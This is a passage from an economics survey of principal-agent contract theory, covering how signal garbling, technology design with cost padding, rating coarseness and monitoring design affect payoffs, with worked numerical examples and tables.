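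For example, suppose the agent values *t* at √*t*. A cheap action brings in 2 and costs 1, and a costly action brings in 10 and costs 2, with costs in the agent's units of value. A sure payment of 1 covers the cheap action and a sure payment of 4 covers the costly one. The principal's minimum payoff is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and the maximum is 10 − 4 = 6. The table shows three signals that all implement the costly action.

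| Chance of "high" after the costly action | Chance of "high" after the cheap action | Bonus | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 2/9 | 20.25 | 1 | 0 |

The first two signals are the best for the principal and the best for the agent. Under both, an agent who takes the costly action always gets the bonus, so he bears no risk. The last signal is the worst possible for both sides. The agent values the bonus at √20.25 = 4.5 but receives it only four times in nine, so it is worth 2 to him, just enough to make up for taking the costly action. The principal pays 9 on average for work the agent would have done for a sure payment of 4. The other 5 only compensates the agent for the risk that the signal creates. A rarer high message with a larger bonus therefore destroys value here, although it would make no difference to a risk-neutral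 agent.

The choice of welfare measure also matters more. Under Lin and Zhang's formulas, a planner in this example who maximizes the sum of the payoffs gives the principal 6 and the agent 0. One who maximizes the product gives them about 3.19 and 0.61, and one who maximizes the smaller payoff gives them 1 each.

Adding the payoffs is hard to justify here, because the principal's payoff is in money and the agent's is in units of value. If we multiply *v* and both costs by ten, the agent behaves as before under every contract, but a planner who adds the payoffs switches to the agent's best signal, where the total is 1 + 10 = 11. Using the product of the payoffs avoids this problem, since multiplying one payoff by ten doesn't change the best choice.

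### When the principal can fine the agent

Babichenko and colleagues also drop limited liability. The regulator can still implement exactly the same actions, but the agent always ends up with zero (Theorem 5.1).

As in the standard model, the principal can remove a risk-neutral agent's rent by cutting every payment by the same amount. The printed proof does this for a risk-averse agent too, but the same cut hurts such an agent more when pay is low, so it could change which action the agent prefers. The argument works if the principal instead cuts each payment by whatever amount lowers the agent's utility equally, because all actions then become worse by the same amount.

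In the first example, the agent's best signal sends "high" two-thirds of the time after the cheaper actions. With limited liability, the principal pays 9 after a high message and nothing after a low one. If fines are possible, the principal can pay 4 after a high message and fine the agent 5 after a low one. Action 3 never leads to a fine, and the pay of 4 just covers its cost. Action 1 earns the agent 4 × 2/3 − 5 × 1/3 = 1 on average, also just covering its cost. The agent still takes action 3, but the principal now keeps the whole surplus of 6.

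A risk-neutral agent therefore gains nothing from choosing the signal unless the principal cannot impose fines. The signal can still affect the principal, because it may hide action 3 and leave only the surplus of 4 from action 2. If the agent is risk-averse, the signal can also make the principal pay the agent for bearing risk. In the square-root example, the principal's payoff can be anything from 1 to 6, while the agent always gets zero.

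### Signals that can only be slightly wrong

A regulator may not be free to choose any signal. A workplace inspector, for example, might confuse careful work with very careful work, but not with no work at all. In a version presented in 2024, Babichenko and colleagues number the *n* actions and use the same numbers as messages. After action *i*, the message must lie between *i* − *k* and *i* + *k*. The principal sees the action exactly when *k* is 0, and the limit no longer restricts the regulator when *k* is *n* − 1, because any message can then follow any action.

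Under the paper's condition, the regulator can implement an action if and only if the action's surplus is at least the smallest surplus in every run of 2*k* + 1 consecutive actions. Suppose five actions, in order of cost, have surpluses of 1, 5, 6, 4 and 3.

| Largest error *k* | Actions the regulator can implement | Lowest surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 or more | all five | 1 |

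When *k* is 1, the smallest surplus among actions 2, 3 and 4 is 4, which rules out action 5, whose surplus is 3. Suppose the principal offers the same bonus after messages 3, 4 and 5. Action 4 always earns it, because its message can't be lower than 3. Action 1 never earns it, because its message can't be higher than 2. If the principal sets the smallest bonus at which the agent is willing to take the job, the agent must take action 2, 3 or 4, since action 5 costs more than action 4 and earns no more. The agent breaks even, so under any signal the principal can keep the whole surplus of that action, which is at least 4. The same argument works for any run of 2*k* + 1 actions if the principal pays the bonus for every message from the middle of the run upward.

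The regulator can implement action 4 by merging messages. Actions 1, 2 and 3 all produce message 2, while actions 4 and 5 produce messages 4 and 5, so the message number never differs from the action number by more than one. An agent who will be paid for message 2 takes action 1, the least costly of the three, so the principal cannot induce action 2 or 3. Of actions 1, 4 and 5, action 4 has the largest surplus, and the principal pays for it.

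In general, the regulator merges each action that is no better than the intended one with any better actions that directly follow it. If the condition holds, at most 2*k* better actions come in a row, so one message near the middle of the group is close enough to all of them.

The condition needs care at the ends of the list. When *k* is *n* − 1, a run would have to contain 2*n* − 1 actions, but there are fewer than that whenever *n* is above 1. Taken literally, the condition would then allow every action, but Theorem 3.1 rules out any action with a smaller surplus than action 1. The two results agree if action 1 counts as a run by itself, which the flat payment also implies because it gets the principal action 1 under any signal. The most costly action must not count by itself. If it did, its surplus would become a minimum for the principal, but an unrestricted regulator can make that action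 look like less costly ones. The intended action also needs a surplus of at least zero, because the principal can always pay nothing.

This condition determines which actions the regulator can implement, but not how the two sides divide the surplus. Small errors in the message can still give the agent a large rent. In the example with three actions, the agent's best division requires messages that are off by at most one place. After action 3, the regulator sends message 2. After the cheaper actions, it sends message 2 two-thirds of the time and message 1 otherwise. Message 2 then serves as the high message, and the agent gets 5.

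The problem becomes much harder if there are also upper limits on some of the probabilities, for example if message 2 may follow action 1 at most 30% of the time. Babichenko and colleagues prove that deciding whether the regulator can implement a given action is then NP-complete. No method can solve every such case quickly as the number of actions grows, unless fast methods also exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The limits can prevent the regulator from merging actions completely, as the signal for action 4 does. Without the limits, the proofs give the signal directly, and a computer can find it quickly. The hardness result concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a contract with only a few actions may still be easy to work out.

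### The parallel with price discrimination

Babichenko and colleagues compare their result with *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), in which Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris study a monopolist who sells to consumers with different values for a good. Information about the consumers lets the seller divide them into groups and charge each group a different price. Both papers are about which pairs of payoffs some information could produce.

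Suppose ten consumers each want one unit of a good that costs nothing to make. Four would pay up to 1 and six would pay up to 2, so trade can create a surplus of at most 16. A seller who knows nothing about individual consumers charges 2 and earns 12, since a price of 1 would bring in only 10. The six who buy pay exactly what the good is worth to them, so consumers gain nothing. A seller who knows each consumer's value charges each one that value and earns 16, and consumers again gain nothing.

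Partial information can help the consumers. Suppose the seller learns only which of two groups each consumer is in. One group has all four low-value consumers and four high-value ones, and the other has the remaining two high-value consumers. In the mixed group, prices of 1 and 2 both bring in 8, so the seller is willing to charge 1, and the four high-value consumers there gain 1 each. The seller earns 8 from the mixed group and 4 from the other, so profit is still 12, and the consumers get the remaining surplus of 4.

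The seller can always get 12 by ignoring the information, just as the principal can always get the surplus from action 1 with a flat payment. In both cases, information can divide the gains above that minimum in any way. The best information for the weaker side makes the seller indifferent between two prices and, likewise, the principal indifferent between two actions.

The sets of payoffs have different shapes, though. The seller deals with many consumers and can sell to some and not others. The possible payoffs therefore fill a triangle, in which the seller gets at least 12, the consumers get at least zero and the total is at most 16. A risk-neutral agent takes a single action, so the agent's and principal's payoffs must add up to the surplus from that action. In the example with three actions, they can add up only to 6, 4 or 1.

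The regulator could fill the gaps by drawing the signal at random and announcing it before the principal offers a contract. For example, drawing the principal's best signals for actions 2 and 3 with equal probability would give the principal 5 on average and the agent zero. Average payoffs could then take any values for which the principal gets at least 1, the agent gets at least zero and the total is at most 6. These payoffs form a triangle like the one for price discrimination.

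## When output is the only signal: the agent designs the production technology

A separate message helps the agent only if the principal cannot base pay on output. If the principal can do so, the agent may still be able to choose the production technology, meaning how output depends on effort. For example, an entrepreneur chooses a product and a business model before asking a venture capitalist for money, and these choices determine which results will be easy to produce. In *Optimal technology design*, Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023) work out which technology such an agent would choose.

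In their model, output can be any number between 0 and 1. The agent first chooses a project, which sets a cost for every probability distribution of output. The agent can set that cost at zero or so high that nobody would want the distribution, and designing the project costs nothing. The principal sees the project and offers a payment of zero or more for each output. The agent then picks a distribution and bears its cost. Both sides are risk-neutral.

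The most efficient project would produce an output of 1 at no cost, which gives a surplus of 1. But the principal would then pay the agent nothing. To earn a rent, the agent has to make high output costly.

### Why the agent prefers all-or-nothing output

Garrett and colleagues show that the agent can always do at least as well with a binary project, in which output is either 0 or 1. Their proof converts any other project into a binary one.

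Suppose the agent can produce exactly 0.5 for free or exactly 0.9 at a cost of 0.2. The principal can then tell from output what the agent did, so she pays 0.2 for an output of 0.9. This just covers the agent's cost and leaves the principal with 0.7.

The agent could instead replace each output with a gamble that has the same average. The free action then yields 1 with probability 0.5, and the costly one yields 1 with probability 0.9. This is a garbling of the original output, and it makes the costly action harder to reward because the free action also succeeds half the time. The bonus for success has to satisfy 0.9*b* − 0.2 ≥ 0.5*b*, so it must be at least 0.5, and the expected payment rises from 0.2 to 0.45. With this much noise, the principal would keep only 0.45 after paying the bonus, less than the 0.5 from paying nothing, so the principal offers no bonus and the agent again earns nothing.

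The agent can fix this by making the costly action less costly. If it costs about 0.09, a bonus of about 0.22 is enough, and the expected payment returns to 0.2.

| Project | Expected payment | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain outputs, cost 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing, cost 0.2 | 0 (pays nothing) | 0.50 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing, cost 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The same two steps work for any project. In a binary project, a bonus of *b* gives the agent an expected payment of *b* times the expected output. Paying the agent a share *b* of output does the same in the original project, so the binary project gives the principal no new opportunities. The agent then lowers the cost of the intended action until the old expected payment is just enough to induce it, and makes any action with a higher expected output prohibitively costly.

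The new cost is never higher than the original one. If it were, a slightly smaller share of output would have induced at least the same expected output in the original project, and the principal would have chosen that cheaper contract. So the principal gets the same as before and the agent gets at least as much.

Here the agent chooses a task that either succeeds or fails, because this limits what the principal can learn about effort from output. Textbooks often assume such a task to keep the mathematics simple.

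### The optimal project

A binary project is defined by the cost *C*(*q*) of each probability of success *q*. An agent offered a bonus *b* for success raises *q* until the marginal cost *C*′(*q*) equals *b*. To induce *q*, the principal must therefore offer a bonus of *C*′(*q*), which leaves an expected profit of *q*(1 − *C*′(*q*)).

Suppose the agent wants the principal to pay for certain success and is willing to leave the principal a profit of *π*. The bonus is then 1 − *π*. The principal must not be able to earn more by settling for a lower chance of success, so for every *q*

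*q*(1 − *C*′(*q*)) ≤ *π*, which gives *C*′(*q*) ≥ 1 − *π*/*q*.

The agent bears every marginal cost up to certain success, so each should be as low as this condition allows. The marginal cost can be zero below *q* = *π*. From *π* to 1 it should equal 1 − *π*/*q*, which makes the principal indifferent among all chances of success in that range. If the principal strictly preferred certain success to one of them, the agent could cut the marginal cost there and keep the saving.

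Adding up the marginal costs gives a total of 1 − *π* + *π* ln *π* for certain success, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting this from the bonus leaves the agent with

(1 − *π*) − (1 − *π* + *π* ln *π*) = −*π* ln *π*.

This is largest when *π* = 1/*e*, or about 0.368, and at that point the agent's payoff is also 1/*e*. (If the agent aimed for a chance of success *μ* below 1, the payoff would be *π* ln(*μ*/*π*), which is smaller.) The agent's best project looks like this:

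| Chance of success | Bonus needed | Total cost | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.264 | 0.019 | 0.368 | 0.113 |
| 0.75 | 0.509 | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The principal earns the same in every row. As in the earlier models, the result assumes that an indifferent principal does what the agent wants, which here means offering the largest of these bonuses.

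Setting the bonus equal to marginal cost relies on the first-order approach, which can fail, so Garrett and colleagues also give a proof that avoids it. When the bonus rises slightly, the agent's best payoff rises by the increase times the chance of success. At a bonus of *b*, the chance of success cannot exceed *π*/(1 − *b*), because otherwise the principal could earn more than *π* by offering that bonus. The agent gets nothing at a bonus of zero, so integrating *π*/(1 − *b*) from 0 to 1 − *π* gives the most the agent can get at a bonus of 1 − *π*, which is again −*π* ln *π*.

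### The surplus the agent wastes

The two payoffs add up to 2/*e*, about 0.736, out of a possible surplus of 1. The missing 0.264 is the cost of certain success in the last row of the table. The agent deliberately built that cost into the project and then has to bear it. Garrett and colleagues call this a form of cost padding and compare it with Averch and Johnson's 1962 observation that regulated firms have an incentive to inflate their capital costs.

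Once the project is in place, there is no further inefficiency. The marginal cost of success is always below 1, the value of success, so certain success is efficient given the project. An outsider who took the technology as fixed would therefore see no inefficiency.

The agent could leave the principal with less than 1/*e*, but only by adding more cost:

| Principal's profit | Bonus | Cost of certain success | Agent | Total |
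|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.670 | 0.230 | 0.330 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.478 | 0.322 | 0.522 |
| 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.094 | 0.306 | 0.906 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.995 |

A principal who expects only 0.10 from certain success would readily accept a lower chance of success in return for paying a smaller bonus. To prevent this, the agent has to make those lower chances expensive, and the extra cost uses up most of the large bonus.

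The formula also gives every pair of payoffs that can arise under some technology. The principal's payoff *π* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's can be anything from 0 to −*π* ln *π*. Adding the same fixed cost to every distribution produces the agent's payoffs below that maximum. If the principal gets 0.5, for example, the agent can get at most about 0.347, and a fixed cost of 0.247 would reduce that to 0.1. This set covers all technologies, whereas the set for signals of actions is for a single given technology.

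This result applies even if the agent has no influence over the technology. Whenever a risk-neutral agent with limited liability is paid based on output, the agent's rent is at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the highest possible output.

Competition between agents reduces the waste. Garrett and colleagues study a market where a principal can reject an agent and look for another. If searching is worth 0.6 to the principal, the agent has to offer at least that much. By the formula, the agent then earns about 0.306, and the padding falls from 0.264 to 0.094.

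### When the agent dislikes risk

Making output all-or-nothing also makes pay riskier, so this first step of the proof might leave a risk-averse agent worse off. Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Online Appendix to Optimal Technology Design*, avoid this problem by first finding the best binary projects and then showing that every other project is worse for the agent than one of them. In the best project, success is certain, so the agent bears no risk.

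If the agent values a payment *t* at *v*(*t*), the marginal cost of success becomes *v*(1 − *π*/*q*) instead of 1 − *π*/*q*. The principal is still indifferent among all chances of success from *π* to 1, but the payoffs are no longer 1/*e*. If *v*(*t*) = √*t*, for example, the agent's best project leaves the principal about 0.58, compared with 0.37 before, and the bonus is about 0.42. The principal gets more because each extra unit of payment is worth less to this agent, who therefore gains less from a project that requires a large bonus.

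### The same number in a model of trade

The payoff of 1/*e* had already appeared in a model without effort, in *Information design in the holdup problem* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2020). In that model, a buyer chooses the probability distribution of a good's value to them, which can be any distribution on values between 0 and 1. The seller sees the distribution but not the actual value, and sets a price. The buyer then learns the value and decides whether to buy.

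This is a hold-up problem, in which one side invests before bargaining and the other side can then claim the returns. A buyer who is certain to value the good at 1 will have to pay 1 for it. *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2016), the earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a student who chooses a course and an employer who sees the course but not how productive it has made the student.

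Under the buyer's best distribution, the good is worth at least *p* to the buyer with probability 1/(*ep*), for every price *p* from 1/*e* to 1. The seller expects to earn *p* × 1/(*ep*) = 1/*e* at any of those prices and charges the lowest, so the buyer always buys. The good is worth 2/*e* on average, so the buyer and seller each expect to get 1/*e*. The rest of the possible surplus is lost because the buyer chose to value the good less than they could have.

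Garrett and colleagues show that the two problems are the same. The principal's share of each success, 1 − *b*, corresponds to the seller's price, and the chance of success corresponds to the chance of a sale. The principal has to accept a smaller share to raise the chance of success, just as a seller has to cut the price to sell more. The agent's rent is the area between the demand curve and the price, the usual measure of a buyer's gain.

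The waste disappears if the buyer cannot easily raise the average value. Condorelli and Szentes also study a buyer whose average value cannot exceed a limit. If the limit is below 2/*e*, the buyer sets the average at the limit and chooses only how to spread the values. With an average of 0.5 and a highest value of 1, the price is about 0.19 and the buyer keeps about 0.31. If the average stays at 0.5, raising the highest value to 10 lowers the price to about 0.09, and raising it to 100 lowers the price to about 0.06. With no upper limit on the highest value, the buyer can get almost the entire surplus by making the good very valuable on rare occasions and worth little the rest of the time.

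### A buyer who can choose only what to learn

*Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) fixes the distribution of values and lets the buyer choose a signal about the value instead. The seller knows how informative the signal is but does not see what the buyer learns from it. The buyer's decision depends only on the resulting estimate of the value, so choosing a signal amounts to choosing a distribution of estimates. The estimates must have the same average as the true values and be no more spread out.

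If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a fully informed buyer faces a price of 0.5 and buys half the time. The seller earns 0.25, the buyer gains 0.125, and another 0.125 is lost on sales that never happen. The buyer's best signal produces estimates of the value between about 0.20 and 0.87, again spread so that the seller earns the same at every price in that range. The seller charges about 0.20 and the buyer always buys, so the buyer's gain rises to about 0.30 and they share the full surplus of 0.5.

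The signal's only purpose is to keep the price down. It doesn't help the buyer decide whether to buy, since the buyer buys after every message, even in some cases where the good is worth less than the price. Roesler and Szentes prove that the buyer's best signal also gives the seller the lowest profit that any signal can. The possible payoffs form a triangle, as in price discrimination. The seller gets at least this minimum, the buyer gets at least zero, and the total is at most the good's average value.

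The buyer's gain depends on the seller knowing which signal the buyer has. In *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021), the buyer purchases a signal privately. As the cost of information shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium that is worst for both buyer and seller among those possible when information is free.

### Why the agent wastes surplus here but not with a separate signal

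No surplus is lost when the buyer changes only what the parties know, as in Roesler and Szentes, but about a quarter is lost when the buyer changes the value of the good itself, as in Condorelli and Szentes. Garbling a signal differs from designing the production technology in the same way. Mahzoon and colleagues describe technology design as perhaps the closest model to their own, but they keep the technology fixed, and their agent can often take everything above the free-effort payoff without any added cost.

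In the running example, the agent's best auditor raises an idle agent's chance of a high message from 0.2 to 0.5, but an idle agent still produces only 0.2 on average. If the agent instead designed a technology in which idling succeeded half the time, the principal would receive 0.5 without paying and would pay for work only on much better terms. When output is the only signal, an idle agent can raise the chance of a high signal only by actually producing more. The agent therefore has to rely on cost to make success expensive for the principal.

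In that example, the agent earns 0.4 with the lenient auditor. This is above the limit of 1/*e*, even though working has a cost of 0.4 that the agent cannot change. The limit applies only when pay depends on output.

An agent who could choose both the technology and a separate signal would waste almost nothing. Suppose the agent designs a task that costs 0.01 and always succeeds, while idling is free and always fails, and picks an auditor who reports every success and 99% of failures as high. To make the agent work, the bonus *b* for a high report must satisfy *b* − 0.01 ≥ 0.99*b*, so the principal has to pay 1, and the agent keeps 0.99.

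### Objections to free and permanent design

Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that real projects take money to develop and that many technologies are impossible, but they leave costly design to future work. Suppose each chance of success has a genuine minimum cost. If that minimum is never higher than the corresponding cost in the agent's best project, the agent still chooses that project, but less of its cost is padding. For example, if the genuine costs are three-quarters of the project's costs, the waste falls from about 0.26 to about 0.07. If expected output cannot exceed some number *m* below 1, the bonus stays at 1 − 1/*e* and each side gets *m*/*e*. The result would change if noise in the environment ruled out all-or-nothing output, or if a binary technology were too expensive to set up.

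*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies a more restricted agent, who starts with a given set of actions and chooses which to disclose. The principal believes the disclosed actions are the only ones and offers the contract that would be best if that were true. The agent's best choice no longer has an explicit formula.

A second objection is that both sides could gain by scrapping the padded project after they meet. Garrett and colleagues reply that the principal may not know a better project exists, as when a venture capitalist sees only the business plan the entrepreneur presents. They add that if the project required a large, irreversible investment, changing it may cost more than it would save. For a project whose best possible output is worth $10 million, the padding comes to about $2.6 million, so a redesign would have to cost at least that much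 for this second reply to hold.

The agent also has a reason to remove the padding in secret once the contract is signed. Without it, the agent would bear no cost and keep the whole bonus of 0.632 instead of 0.368. A principal who expected this would offer almost nothing. Condorelli and Szentes find the same problem in their model, where the buyer ends up with zero if the seller cannot see the buyer's choice. Garrett and colleagues reply that changes may be too expensive for the agent as well, or that the principal may monitor the project and block them.

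These replies are in tension with the assumption that design is free, because they require that the agent can choose any technology at no cost before the contract but finds it costly to change afterward. This is plausible for an entrepreneur who picks one of several equally expensive business models and then spends years building it. It is less plausible for an employee who adds unnecessary steps to a task, since they can skip those steps when nobody is looking.

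## What a limit on the number or cost of signals does to the contract

In the models so far, whoever designs the signal can use any number of messages for free. Employers rarely have that freedom. A call centre may record thousands of hours of conversation, but it gives its staff ratings such as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", and it has to pay to turn the recordings into ratings.

### When two messages cost the principal nothing

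A limit of two messages does no harm if the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. The principal can use the same lottery that makes a binary signal enough for the agent, replacing the different wages with a single bonus paid with a probability proportional to the original wage.

In the earlier example with outputs of 0, 1 and 2, the cheapest contract for top effort pays about 0.62 after output 2 and 0.29 after output 0. A bonus of 0.62 for a "high" rating gives the same expected pay after each output if the rating is "high" after every output of 2 and after 46% of zeros. But these odds reproduce only this contract, so a principal who wanted a different effort would need different odds.

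The argument fails if the principal cannot draw lots. Li and Yang (2020), in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, mostly rule out random ratings, because rating employees on anything but performance can lead to appeals, lawsuits and resignations. Such a ban can be expensive. Without the lottery, the only two-message signal that makes the salesperson with two regions cover both of them reports whether there was a sale, which raises the expected payment from 0.667 to 0.8. (With only two efforts, the ban does no harm, because the principal pays only after the best evidence anyway.)

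The argument also fails if the agent dislikes risk. An agent who values a payment *t* at √*t* is indifferent between a sure wage of 4 and a lottery that pays 16 or nothing with equal probability, so replacing the wage with the lottery doubles the average payment from 4 to 8.

### Paying for finer ratings

Li and Yang study a risk-averse agent who either works, at a cost of *c*, or shirks for free. The principal sorts the agent's performance data into at most *K* categories and sets a wage of zero or more for each. The principal's total cost is

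expected wage + *μ* × information in the rating,

where *μ* is the price of processing data. The amount of information depends only on how probable each category is, and it rises whenever the principal splits a category in two. One possible measure is the number of categories. Another is entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right category.

Li and Yang give each piece of data a value *z*, equal to one minus its likelihood ratio. A high *z* is good evidence of work. Mahzoon and colleagues describe messages by the same number. Li and Yang prove that the best rating follows a cut-off rule, which divides the range of *z* into intervals, and the agent earns more when *z* falls in a higher interval.

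Suppose the rule fails, so that a well-paid category contains some weak evidence and a worse-paid one some stronger evidence. The principal can swap equally probable amounts of the weak and stronger evidence. Each category is as probable as before, so processing costs the same, but high pay now follows better evidence and the principal can motivate the agent more cheaply. The principal also never keeps two categories with the same average *z*, since merging them would save processing costs without weakening incentives.

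In Li and Yang's worked example, the agent values a wage at its square root, and *z* is equally likely to take any value from −1/2 to 1/2 if the agent works. If category *n* has probability *π*ₙ, average value *z*ₙ and wage *w*ₙ, the agent works only if the sum of *π*ₙ√*w*ₙ*z*ₙ is at least *c*. The cheapest wages that achieve this cost

*c*² / (sum of *π*ₙ*z*ₙ² over the categories with positive *z*ₙ).

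With two categories, the best cut-off is 1/6. The upper category then has probability 1/3 and an average value of 1/3, so the expected wage is *c*²/(1/27) = 27*c*². The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Categories | Cut-offs | Wages | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 0, 81*c*² | 27*c*² |
| 3 | 1/10, 3/10 | 0, 25*c*², 100*c*² | 25*c*² |
| 4 | 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 | 0, 12.25*c*², 49*c*², 110.25*c*² | 24.5*c*² |
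| No limit | – | 0, then rising to 144*c*² | 24*c*² |

With *N* categories, the expected wage is 24*c*² + 6*c*²/(*N*(*N* − 1)), so the savings from adding categories shrink quickly. A third category saves 2*c*², a fourth saves 0.5*c*² and a fifth saves 0.2*c*². If each extra category costs *c*² to run, the principal stops at three. Even with unlimited categories, the expected wage falls only to 24*c*², far above the *c*² the principal would pay if effort were visible, because the underlying data are a weak signal of effort.

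The agent gains nothing from coarse ratings here, because in every row an agent who works is left with 2*c* after the cost of effort. The extra wages under two categories only compensate for the extra risk.

Li and Yang also show that when processing becomes cheaper, the rating carries more information and the average wage falls. They cite surveys by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who found that manufacturers with better access to information technology grade their workers more finely. If the principal can use random ratings and the cost of information is based on a measure related to entropy, the sharp cut-offs disappear, and better evidence makes a better-paid rating gradually more likely.

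### Rating a team, or several tasks

With two agents, each piece of data has two values, one for each agent's effort, so it is a point in a plane. Li and Yang show that the best categories are polygons. If the principal can use only two categories, a straight line separates them. A downward-sloping line rewards both agents when their joint performance is good, as in a team, while an upward-sloping line rewards whichever agent did better, as in a tournament. Rating each agent separately takes at least four categories, because each agent can do well or badly.

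Li and Yang conclude that group evaluation is cheaper when each category costs enough, even if each agent's results carry no information about the other's effort. Economists had usually explained group pay by shared luck, such as a bad season that hurts every salesperson.

Categories may have to be very costly, though, before a team bonus is cheaper than rating agents separately. Suppose two agents each have the preferences and data of the square-root example. Rating them separately costs 27*c*² each, or 54*c*² in all. A team bonus that both receive when their values add up to at least 1/4 costs about 114*c*², because each agent's pay depends on the other's luck. A tournament between them costs 144*c*². The team bonus is therefore cheaper only if dropping two categories saves more than about 60*c*², which exceeds the wage bill under separate ratings.

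An agent with several tasks can shirk in several ways, and each piece of data has a separate value for each way. The best rating combines these values into a single weighted score and applies cut-offs to it. The weights are largest for the kinds of shirking that most tempt the agent. In Li and Yang's example, a cashier has to scan items skilfully and be warm to customers. In their simulation with two rating categories, more precise scanner data make the cashier less inclined to neglect scanning. The principal should then shift attention to customer feedback, because being cold to customers is now the greater temptation.

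### Monitoring bought over time

Li and Yang's principal already has the data and pays only to sort them, while the principal in *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) also has to buy the data. The agent chooses effort once. The principal then watches a running total that grows at a rate equal to effort, plus random noise, and pays for each unit of time. The contract specifies when to stop watching and what to pay the agent, which can never be less than a minimum wage.

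Pay depends only on the gap between the running total and the amount the target effort would have produced on average by then, which Georgiadis and Szentes call the score. If the agent makes the target effort, the score averages zero whatever the stopping rule. Conversely, the principal can produce any distribution of scores with an average of zero and a finite variance by choosing when to stop, and the expected watching time equals the variance. The principal therefore chooses a distribution of scores, at a cost equal to its variance, and a wage for each score.

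The best contract uses only two scores, although the principal could use infinitely many. The principal watches until the score reaches an upper or a lower threshold, then pays a bonus at the upper one and the minimum wage at the lower one. This holds for any agent with constant absolute risk aversion, and for agents with constant relative risk aversion if the coefficient is above one-half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent values a payment *t* at ln *t*, the minimum wage is 1, a unit of watching time costs 1, and the marginal cost of effort at the target is also 1. The principal stops when the score reaches about −0.54 or 2.86. The agent receives about 8.9 in the second case, which happens 16% of the time. The expected wage is about 2.27 and watching costs about 1.55, for a total of 3.82. If the principal had to watch for a fixed length of time instead, the total would be at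 least 4.73, and the best contract would replace the single bonus that flexible stopping produces with a different wage for every score above a cut-off.

We can see why two scores are enough by putting a price on each unit of incentive. The net cost of a score is then the wage plus the square of the score, minus the value of the incentive that the wage provides. The principal can mix scores as long as they average zero. On a graph of net cost against score, the cheapest mixture uses only scores where a straight line touches the curve from below, on either side of zero. Under the conditions on risk aversion, the line touches the curve at only two points. Georgiadis and Szentes then show that, at some price, the mixture provides exactly the incentive needed.

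This argument uses the first-order approach, which Georgiadis and Szentes show to be valid if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough.

If the agent's coefficient of relative risk aversion is below one-half, no best contract exists. The principal can bring the total cost as close to the minimum wage as desired by promising a large enough bonus with a small enough probability. The agent minds risk so little that a tiny chance of a very large bonus is a cheap incentive, but the principal would need unlimited funds to make the promise credible.

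### Pass-fail pay when data are plentiful

A single bonus can be very close to optimal even when it isn't optimal. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a principal who has many independent signals about a risk-averse agent's single choice of effort, such as repeated scans of a finished part or reviews from every student in a course. They ask how fast the principal's cost falls towards what it would be if effort were visible, as the number of signals grows.

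The best possible contract may be complicated, but the extra cost shrinks exponentially at the same rate under a pass-fail contract. That rate depends on how different the data would look if the agent chose the easier effort level that is hardest to detect. Frick and colleagues measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

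The pass mark has to be lenient. In one of the paper's examples, each signal is 1 if the agent works and 0 if the agent shirks, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The principal would pay about 16.1 if effort were visible. The table shows the extra cost under three contracts, using the preferences chosen in the paper.

| Contract | 5 signals | 10 signals | 20 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
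| Pay rises in a straight line with the average signal | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Pass if the average is at least 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| Pass if the average is at least 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

With ten signals, an agent who shirks would pass the lenient test 38% of the time. The principal makes up for this by widening the gap between the two wages, which costs little because an agent who works fails only about 0.2% of the time. Under the stricter test, an agent who works fails about 6% of the time, and the principal has to pay the agent for bearing that risk.

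Leniency is best here because the principal can set the lower wage below zero, so the agent earns no rent. In the example with ten signals, an agent who fails owes about 4. If limited liability prevents this, letting a shirker pass also raises the agent's rent, so both kinds of error matter. Under pass-fail pay, the extra cost still shrinks at the best possible rate, but the pass mark moves to the middle. In the example, that exponential rate is eventually a quarter of what it was without limited liability, so the principal needs about four times as much data for the same improvement. If the agent is also risk-neutral and has only two effort levels, the principal is no longer lenient and pays only after the very best data.

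Limited liability can also reverse the ranking of signals. In another example from Frick and colleagues, one test passes 99% of agents who work and fails 80% of those who shirk. A second test passes only 80% of those who work but fails 99% of those who shirk. If the principal has enough data and can impose moderate fines on a risk-averse agent, she prefers the first test, because a failure is strong evidence of shirking. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, she prefers the second, because only the likelihood ratio of a pass (shirking to working) then matters, and it is about 0.01 for the second test and 0.20 for the first.

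Frick and colleagues see some support for lenient cut-offs in a 1998 survey by Joseph and Kalwani. When asked what share of workers receive the bonus, firms with bonus contracts most often answered 75% to 100%. Georgiadis and Szentes's model does not generally predict such high shares, since it can produce a contract in which the agent receives the bonus 16% of the time.

Some researchers assume simple pay from the start. Jeong and colleagues, for instance, limit their contracts for running control systems to two payments so that the agent can easily understand them.

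### The cost of writing and enforcing a contract

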